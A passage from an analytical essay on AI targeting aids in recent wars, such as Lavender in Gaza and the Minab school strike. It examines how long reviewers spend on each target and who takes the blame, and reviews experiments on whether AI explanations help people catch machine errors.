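The claims about how officers used Lavender rest on unnamed intelligence sources, cited by Abraham (2024) in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, and by McKernan and Davies (2024) in *‘The machine did it coldly’*, a report for the Guardian. The sources said that Lavender had at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their accounts, they also said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and that Israeli intelligence knew it was only 90 per cent accurate.

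An extract from Abraham's article in Longreads (2024) reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. This check would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male civil defence worker, and Fortune reports that the data behind the scores included some civil defence workers. If the testimony is accurate, a better display would have made little difference, because reading the reasons was not part of the officers' task.

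The IDF denies that software chose its targets. In April 2024 it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who might be one (The Washington Times, 2024). It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024).

The IDF's longer account describes several human checks. An analyst must independently examine the basis of a Habsora suggestion, including its sources, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, considering legal and humanitarian factors. Each strike needs its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. Neither tool may serve as the sole basis for identifying a target.

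This procedure depends on some kind of explanation display, since the analyst has to see which sources a suggestion is based on. But the account covers who must check and what they must consider, without giving the time per review or the share of suggestions that analysts reject. The army could have required independent examination while some officers spent 20 seconds on each name. Washington Post reporting, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, offers the critics some support because it describes a debate among senior Israeli officers over whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model during operations.

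### Twenty seconds or fifteen minutes

The figures help estimate how much time different standards of review would take, although the testimony does not establish that officers reviewed all 37,000 people or that every officer worked at the same speed. The table also includes the 72 seconds per decision implied by the US Army's hopes for Maven, and assumes an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute.

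| Time per person | Total for 37,000 people | With 50 reviewers working eight hours a day | Most that a reviewer could read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | About 206 hours | Half a day | 80 words |
| 72 seconds | 740 hours | Just under two days | About 290 words |
| 15 minutes | 9,250 hours | 23 days | 3,600 words |

In 20 seconds, a reviewer could take in a photograph, a score and two or three short reasons, and might notice an obvious mismatch, but would have no time to open the sources. In 15 minutes, the reviewer could read a few pages of evidence, compare the dates of the sources, listen to part of an intercepted call and ask a colleague about it. This might reveal that the suspect's phone had changed hands a month earlier, but the reviewer probably could not establish who else was living in the building.

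If a tenth of the people on the list did not belong there, it contained 3,700 errors. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people whom it could not lawfully target. This follows only if some of the errors survived review and led to strikes. With so many errors, that would be hard to avoid, since reviewers who caught nine in ten would still have missed 370. But the calculation treats everyone on the list as a candidate for attack, and the IDF says that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target.

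### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The attack killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. According to press reports, AI systems played a part in the operation, but by mid-July the US Department of Defense had not issued an official statement.

Woodcock and Dorsey draw on the New York Times, Bloomberg and a Sky documentary to argue that the main problem was old data. Analysts reportedly knew that parts of the US target database relevant to Minab were out of date, and someone had raised concerns about the school's classification years earlier. In the documentary, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said records went years without review, although internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. Woodcock and Dorsey treat his account as an allegation that still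 needs proof.

Suppose a targeting aid had recommended the site because of its database entry. A display that cited the entry would have shown the true reason for the recommendation, but the entry would have been out of date. A fuller account of how the model worked would not have revealed this. The date the entry was last checked might have, if the reviewer had time to ask for a new image.

The pace left little time for such requests. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets within 96 hours early in the campaign, and that xAI's language model Grok generated 2,000 of them. That is an average of one target every 69 seconds, which shows how fast outdated entries could lead to strikes. The time anyone spent on a particular target can't be worked out from this average, because several teams may have worked at once and staff may have prepared some targets long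 before.

### How practice lowers the standard

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, explains how reviews like these might come to count as human control. She argues that states follow social norms as well as written rules, and that these norms are unstated ideas of what is appropriate that develop from what states do.

Bode's history begins in the 1960s with air defence. People were too slow to stop low-flying missiles, so designers automated more and more of the work. Operators became supervisors with little to do until they suddenly had to make a decision within seconds, often about a process they could not follow. She finds that such problems contributed to the shooting down of three civilian airliners and to two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target, moved human judgement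 further from the strike. The anti-personnel models she examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, during which the situation on the ground may change.

Bode sees targeting aids as extending the same trend to earlier stages of the decision. She concludes that states have gradually come to accept a reduced form of human control as appropriate, without deciding to do so. This is a problem for policies that require only "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" judgement. If practice determines what is appropriate, a 20-second review using a display could come to be accepted as appropriate judgement.

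Under IHL, commanders are judged by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that if fast approvals become normal, people will expect less verification from a reasonable commander and excuse more civilian deaths as honest mistakes.

Bode infers what states accept from what they build and use, which is indirect evidence. States also argue openly about the standard, as they did in Geneva, and an army can break a norm without abolishing it. Her practical advice is sound even if she overestimates how far the norm has shifted. She argues that governments should specify what the person is there to do, such as catch errors, slow the decision down or make sure someone is accountable. A display designed for one of these jobs may be useless for another.

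### Blame without power

A reviewer who can't do the first two jobs may still be left with the third. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

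An explanation display could strengthen a false appearance of control. Suppose a log shows that the screen listed three reasons for attacking a house at 10:14:00, and that the reviewer clicked "approve" at 10:14:20. The strike kills a family, and no fighter was in the house. The army can present the log as proof that an informed person made the decision. It may leave out that the reviewer had to get through 180 targets an hour, and that superiors counted the approvals.

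This is compatible with the incentive that Amoroso and colleagues describe, under which following the machine is the safer choice. A reviewer can reasonably expect before a strike that nobody will punish them for agreeing with the system, and find out afterwards that the army needs someone to blame.

The same log could protect the reviewer. Its timestamps would show the 20 seconds, and the pattern over thousands of approvals would point to whoever set the pace. Whether it protects the reviewer depends largely on what the army records and who may read it. Woodcock and Dorsey hold that legal responsibility remains but becomes harder to attribute, because it is difficult to trace what information people had or ignored. Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to define in advance who answers for the design, deployment and use of an aid, which would make it harder to put all the blame on the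 person who gives final approval.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of displays can answer that speed is a commander's choice, and the critics' own distinctions support them. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent shortage of time from an induced one, which superiors create by making people keep up with a machine. Their example of an inherent shortage is a nuclear attack, in which a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch and checking a warning may use up all the time that AI saves. They regard the shortage in Gaza as induced, and simple arithmetic supports this. Fifty reviewers could have spent 15 minutes on each of the 37,000 people in just over three weeks. At the Gospel's reported rate of 100 targets a day, four reviewers could have spent 15 minutes on each target.

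The critics reply that armies want these aids largely for their speed, and that fear of falling behind an enemy pushes them to go faster still. This is a good reason to expect hurried reviews, but it does not prove that displays can give only the appearance of control, since a commander could use the same display and allow more time. Some reformers therefore propose limits on pace and volume as well as better displays.

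Other people may also have checked the target. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, stresses that human judgement and legal review constrain the use of even the most advanced weapons at several stages. The IDF's account includes at least an analyst, an authorising officer and a commander. If each independently caught half of the wrong targets, only one in eight would get through.

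Independence is hard to preserve, however, when everyone uses the same data. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's Matzpen data unit, praised this feature of Israel's systems in the 2026 war with Iran: "Today everyone is holding the same system with the same data." Shared data helps units coordinate, but three officers relying on one outdated entry may catch no more errors than one officer. The quality of Israel's data is also a serious concern, because Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools its military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

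Targeting without AI also goes wrong. The information about Minab was reportedly out of date before any aid used it. The IDF said its tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage", in a statement to the Washington Post that the NZ Herald carried. Woodcock and Dorsey object to comparing AI with error-prone humans, because humans and AI produce the outcome together. Scale also complicates the comparison. Suppose analysts working by hand produce 50 targets a year and get a fifth of them wrong. If an aid lets them produce 100 targets a day and get only a tenth wrong, they go from ten errors a year to ten a day.

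An army could therefore truthfully report a lower error rate while hitting far more wrong targets, unless its reviewers caught the additional errors. Officers' testimony cannot show whether displayed reasons would help reviewers catch them. That requires comparing reviewers who see the reasons with reviewers who don't, as researchers have done in experiments, including the one with Israeli personnel.

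## Whether explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes

An experiment can compare reviewers who see a system's reasons with reviewers who don't, but the result depends on what the experimenters count. Suppose a targeting aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reviewer handles them as follows.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
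| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 72 | 80 |
| Error-catching rate | 60% | 20% |

With explanations, the reviewer approves twice as many wrong targets, even though most of the usual measures improve. The reviewer accepts 92 recommendations instead of 68, makes eight more correct decisions, and would probably report more trust in the system.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this because there are four right recommendations for every wrong one, and because it counts missing a real launcher and approving an attack on a fuel truck as equally bad. With explanations, the reviewer approves 16 more sound targets and eight more wrong ones, so anyone who thinks one wrong strike is worse than two missed launchers should prefer the reviewer without explanations.

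The error-catching rate can mislead too, since a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100 per cent. A useful experiment therefore reports how people respond to right and wrong recommendations separately. Researchers often ask people for their impressions instead. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of user studies whose questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Such answers can be misleading. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who reported more trust in a language model's reasoning, and agreed with it more, tended to detect fewer of its errors.

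### Written rationales and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of written explanation that language models now produce by default. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI assistant. Half of the answers were wrong, though participants didn't know how many. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

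| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Error-catching rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

As in the invented example, but to a lesser degree, people shown only the explanation agreed with right answers more often and caught fewer wrong ones. People shown only the sources did better on both. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement in catching errors. For a targeting aid, this suggests that a list of source data may be a better safeguard than a fluent paragraph arguing for the target. However, the sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and an outdated target database would not offer the same help.

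In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasively the rationale for a prediction was written. Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were online volunteers. They judged from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and these predictions were right roughly seven times in ten. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale.

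None of the rationales measurably changed people's accuracy. The neutral ones made people follow the prediction significantly more often, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from predictions that were wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow it. The extremely persuasive rationales made people slower. The rationales came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared them with rationales from newer models and did not expect substantially different results.

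The effect may also depend on the user's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer and could then switch to the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for people with experience. The experienced group switched more often, 59.0 per cent of the time, when the explanation was a bar chart. An army that tested displays on its software engineers could therefore choose the wrong one for its targeting officers.

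Showing more of the model's candidate answers doesn't necessarily help either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, where human judgement should matter most. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model got right, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it got wrong. Reviewers may have the same difficulty with the truck that the software rates 48 per cent "launcher" and 45 per cent "fuel truck". Seeing the second label gives them a reason to doubt the first, but may not help them decide which is correct.

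### A logic test and a visual puzzle

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Some of their questions came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which also used LSAT questions. They reused Bansal's expert-written explanations and added rationales written by ChatGPT-5.

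In a study by Cohen and colleagues, 80 participants each answered ten questions with the help of an AI that was right on six and wrong on four. The researchers measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong predictions that a participant rejected *and* replaced with the right answer. This is stricter than an error-catching rate, because a reviewer who rejects the AI's false identification of a vehicle as a launcher has caught the error even if they can't identify the vehicle themselves.

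| What participants saw | Agreed with right predictions | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and AI rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI rationales helped people accept right predictions and recover from wrong ones. The group that saw them was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. This result counts against the claim that explanations merely make people more compliant. But the groups were small, with 20 people in each, and people given rationales still corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong predictions (38 of 80, compared with 22 of 80 without rationales).

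The same team also used visual puzzles in which people infer the missing panel of a pattern. The 100 participants saw no AI help, only a prediction, or a prediction with a rationale, a heat map or probabilities. The prediction more than doubled accuracy, but none of the additions raised it significantly further. Recovery was lowest with AI rationales, at 16.2 per cent, and highest with probabilities, at 37.5 per cent, but these differences were not statistically significant. In a separate study with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues revealed the help in stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when people saw the AI's answer. When they then saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same.

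A plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check a rationale. If the rationale misstates a premise, the reader can see the mistake by looking at the question. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate it back into shapes, which may take as much work as solving the puzzle. Marusich's volunteers couldn't check the rationales conclusively, because a student's profile isn't enough to determine whether the student passed.

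### Results across hundreds of experiments

In *AutoAnalysis*, the largest synthesis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 times the typical spread of scores. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 times that spread.

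Explanations were associated with larger gains from machine assistance, compared with people working alone. This is the best general evidence in their favour, but it comes from an exploratory analysis that can't separate the effect of explanations from that of other features of the experiments. The analysis also didn't measure whether people caught the machine's mistakes. If a machine is better than its users, an explanation can improve their results by leading them to copy the machine more often.

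*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found that explanations made no significant difference. The relative skill of the person and the machine mattered more. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

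One set of experiments in that review shows why. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI also know better when to overrule it. An analyst who has studied launchers for years may be able to tell when the AI is wrong, but a reviewer judging from phone records whether a stranger is a courier is probably less able to.

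### Why people accept explained mistakes

People often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Without explanations or sources, the averages were 2.58 for right answers and 2.81 for wrong ones. With explanations, they were 5.52 and 5.51. The explanations made the answers seem far better justified but gave participants almost no help in telling right from wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65 per cent without explanations or sources to 28 per cent with an explanation.

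Many people also skim explanations, and they miss or ignore contradictions that could warn them of a mistake. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself in this way, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent.

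Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. Those who did caught 37.0 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 24.2 per cent when people saw links but didn't click on them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference doesn't show how much the sources helped.

Longer explanations don't solve this problem. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses research in which longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found a model's reasoning too long and repetitive to follow, and struggled when it went back to correct itself. Omissions are also hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* suggests that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. In targeting, that step might be the assumption that a vehicle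 leaving a missile depot carries missiles.

People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 adults the same problems with GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, and planted a single error in some versions. With a plain sequence of steps, participants found the planted error 95.5 per cent of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 per cent of sound versions. With the most popular format, which presented a plan and then carried it out, they found the error 57.1 per cent of the time and wrongly reported one in 19.2 per cent of sound versions.

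The participants were looking for flaws in reasoning rather than deciding whether to accept a wrong answer, so these rates don't measure how often people would catch a targeting aid's errors. But the study is evidence against choosing a display by asking officers which one they like. It also shows that a display can make sound recommendations look suspect.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain these mixed results by proposing that people check an AI's answer when checking seems worth the effort. They used mazes in which an AI predicted the correct exit. Solving a large maze is hard, but checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall is easy. In a small maze, a drawn route saves little effort because the exit is easy to find. According to a summary in *Exploring automation bias in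 human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, explanations reduced over-reliance under specific conditions, and people valued easy explanations more when the task was hard.

Put simply, checking pays if

cost of checking < chance that the recommendation is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong one.

Suppose a volunteer loses a 60-cent bonus for each wrong answer and thinks one prediction in five is wrong. A check that always reveals an error is then worth 12 cents. If checking means solving the maze, which takes 20 cents' worth of effort, the volunteer will accept the prediction without checking. They will check it if they only have to follow a drawn route, which takes two cents' worth.

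But the explanation may also make an error seem less likely. If it looks so competent that the volunteer expects only one prediction in 50 to be wrong, a check is worth 1.2 cents, and even following the route no longer seems worthwhile. An explanation can therefore make checking easier and still lead people to check less. This could explain why rationales helped with the LSAT questions but not with Marusich's student profiles. Both kinds could make the AI look competent, but only the LSAT rationales gave readers something they could test against the question.

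Lim and colleagues cite a related argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. This is a stricter requirement than helping people understand the answer. A reviewer may understand that the software flagged a man because he often changed his phone, but still be unable to tell whether he is a courier or a phone repairer.

No single length or level of detail makes every explanation easy to check. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which very simple explanations misled psychiatrists the most when the AI was wrong, and another in which complex explanations overloaded people choosing job candidates.

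### What targeting reviewers can check cheaply

A targeting display can meet the condition for some questions and not for others, even on the same screen.

| Question | What the reviewer could check | Is the check cheap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this vehicle a launcher? | The part of the image that the heat map highlights | Often, if the image is sharp and the reviewer knows launchers |
| Is the evidence recent? | The date and time of each source | Yes, if the display gives them |
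| Do two sources support each other? | Where each one came from | Sometimes, if the reviewer can open both |
| Is this person a fighter? | Movements, contacts and the original intelligence | Rarely, because the facts may have innocent explanations |
| Who else would the strike hit? | New images and local knowledge | No, because the answer is usually not on the screen |

Explanation displays are therefore most likely to help an analyst who is looking at a clear image of a familiar object, but medical evidence suggests that they can mislead experts even then. Reading a mammogram resembles checking the software's detections in a drone image, because in both tasks an expert examines a picture with a highlighted region. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heat maps improved accuracy only when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the heat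 maps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. A targeting analyst who does the same might examine the tube behind a truck's cab carefully and overlook the people beside it.

Another study in the review also found that people have more trouble noticing what an AI has missed than noticing a false alarm. This is a problem under the laws of war, which require reviewers to consider bystanders as well as the target. When the software mistakes an object for a launcher, it draws a box around it that the reviewer can check, but nothing on the screen draws attention to a family it failed to detect.

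Time pressure can rule out even a simple check. The US Army's hopes for Maven imply a pace of 72 seconds, in which a reviewer could do little more than compare a highlighted tube with the image. Romeo and Conti's review describes an experiment in which people with less time to make their final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion. They resisted it better in a spatial reasoning task, so time pressure does not always have the same effect.

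Summaries may make mistakes harder to catch by hiding the material reviewers need to check. In a study of hiring, 93 people chose candidates using either a single AI matching score or separate scores for education, skills and personality. Those with the single score checked less, though their decisions were not measurably worse. Commanders, who come late in the chain of approval, are the most likely to receive a summary.

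### From volunteers to officers

Most of these participants had little reason to care if they accepted a wrong answer, whereas an officer who approves a wrong target may kill someone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people doing online piecework benefited less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may understate how much AI would help a motivated professional. Officers also have training, colleagues and sources that the experiments did not provide.

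However, expertise offers only partial protection against an AI's mistakes. In another mammogram study in the review by Romeo and Conti, very experienced radiologists were right 82.3 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The very experienced radiologists were roughly twice as likely to resist a bad suggestion, but they still followed it or otherwise erred more than half the time.

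Higher stakes don't reliably make people check more either. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk was not a significant factor in automation bias across the studies they reviewed. In the hiring study, emphasising people's responsibility for their decisions had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked. These findings undermine the assumption that people will review a decision carefully because it is serious. They don't prove that officers would be equally careless, since none of the participants faced the prospect of killing a civilian.

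Some professionals defer to machines selectively. Romeo and Conti also discuss experiments, including one with 124 police officers, in which people accepted recommendations that agreed with their own judgement and were sceptical of the rest. Such an officer might reject a poor recommendation that seemed surprising but approve an equally poor one that fitted what they already believed about a neighbourhood. An explanation would get the least scrutiny when the officer and the software shared a mistaken assumption.

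The error rates in these experiments also make the results hard to apply to targeting. Kim and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, and Cohen and colleagues made four in ten wrong in their main comparisons, partly because researchers need plenty of errors to measure how people respond. A reviewer whose targeting aid is wrong once in 20 times gets far less practice at spotting errors and has good reason to expect the next recommendation to be sound. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, checking would then seem less worthwhile to the reviewer, even though each wrong approval would do just as much harm.

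Marusich's volunteers also learned after every decision whether they had been right. A reviewer who approves a strike on a fuel truck may never find out, and so may never learn to recognise a bad explanation.

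## What soldiers and cadets do with AI advice

Researchers have rarely tested AI advice on military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the experiments closest to real targeting. In it, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, the cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler and the political scientist Michael Gross used a replica of a working targeting aid to compare strike decisions based on AI with those based on human intelligence. They also examined what changed when participants saw more of the evidence.

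### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

The University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey in which military personnel assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer the human analysts because AI has limits and cannot be held accountable for its mistakes.

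*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI, especially when expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Their abstract, which Schneier reprints, describes the effect of added detail more cautiously, saying that explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of these effects.

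According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added the three points of source data. If so, the researchers tested the effect of that data by comparing two experiments instead of assigning it at random within one. Having analysts in both experiments makes this less of a problem. If the people in the second experiment were simply readier to approve strikes, they would have approved more from both AI and analysts, and the gap between the two would have stayed about the same. But if they were also more used to AI, the gap could have shrunk for a reason unrelated to the source data.

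How the gap closed also matters, because it could mean more strikes or fewer. Suppose participants approve 60 of 100 strikes that an analyst recommends and 50 of 100 that the software recommends. Source data could close the gap by raising the software's figure to 60, or by making participants stricter with the analyst and lowering that figure to 50.

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions recommendations that participants should have rejected. If only 40 of the 100 strikes were justified, participants would have trusted both sources too much, even though they trusted the machine less than the person. The finding of no automation bias therefore means that participants did not favour the machine over a person, but they may not have checked either one enough.

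For the same reason, it is hard to know whether the "more thoughtful" evaluations led to better decisions. The same reader's comment lists some reviewer traits associated with higher approval: vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics. None of these concerns the target, so two officers could look at the same three points of source data and reach different decisions because one was more vengeful.

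A survey can't easily reproduce a twelve-hour shift, a queue of several hundred targets or a superior who counts approvals. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the participants were more careful because researchers were studying them, given reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. Shereshevsky himself calls the research a single study with clear limitations. It is still good evidence against the assumption that military personnel automatically prefer a machine's advice, since the participants used a realistic interface and did the opposite.

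### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues included wrong advice in their experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, 236 cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They had ten seconds, or seven in some rounds. An AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and the cadets could keep their answer or change it. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

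The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of trials in which the AI was wrong (estimate adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
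| Kept their own answer when the AI was right, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. However, the row seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and so had no advice to reject. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 520 of the easier rounds should have included it. The percentages for cadets are based on 516 trials, so they appear to cover nearly every case of AI advice, including those in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft and then saw the AI give the same answer would count as averse.

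By a rough estimate, about 30 of the 229 supposed rejections may reflect real aversion to the AI. This assumes that the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were in practice rounds, and that the AI was right in half of the 516 trials. About 200 of the rejections would then have come from cadets who were already right. In the other 30 or so, cadets kept a wrong answer despite good advice, and these would make up about half of the occasions on which the AI could have corrected them. Even these cadets may not have distrusted the AI, since Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer simply because they are confident in it.

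The figures for bad advice have a similar flaw. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft and then saw the AI make the same mistake kept the wrong answer. The 8.3 per cent measures only how often bad advice changed someone's mind, so it misses these cases, and the cadets probably caught fewer of the AI's errors than the 92 per cent it seems to imply.

The difference between cadets and the public is better supported. It remained after Kahn and colleagues accounted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in AI. They suggest that military training explains it but say they can't prove this. The cadets were also all American, did the task three years after the public, and volunteered from a class in which fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Their attitudes fit the result, though. They were more enthusiastic than the public about the uses of AI, but on balance they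 disagreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

The researchers did not show cadets the AI's reasons, but they described each adviser, human or AI, as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it would be that only if the description were informative. A display that reports test results might therefore make officers rely on a system more even when those results are a poor guide to the case in front of them.

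### When a little knowledge increases reliance

The public sample came from an earlier and much larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults and measured each person's knowledge of AI and how much they had used it. People with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The estimate was 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

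This curve describes reliance rather than error, because the advice was often right and changing an answer was not always a mistake. It also compares different people at one time rather than following the same people through a course. But it gives armies a reason to test officers soon after a short introduction to a targeting aid, when their confidence in it may have grown faster than their knowledge of its limits.

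People's skill at the task also affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong. Whether people preferred human or AI advice also depended on how competent the adviser seemed. When the adviser was well tested, they followed a human analyst most often, but when testing was incomplete, they followed the AI more often than the analyst.

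### Australian trainee officers and a misleading camera

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment on decisions to shoot. The researchers asked 81 trainee officers to act as a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In video clips of about 20 seconds, an unknown person produced either a rifle or a camera or, in a second series, a gun or a phone. The trainees were to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. A third of the clips carried correct labels like those image-recognition software draws on a screen, a third carried incorrect labels and a third had none.

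The labels made no significant difference. In clear footage, trainees made the right decision 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 75.9 per cent with incorrect ones and 78.2 per cent with none. The researchers then blurred the footage for a separate group of 27, expecting them to need the labels more. This group's accuracy was highest with incorrect labels, at 72.2 per cent, probably by chance.

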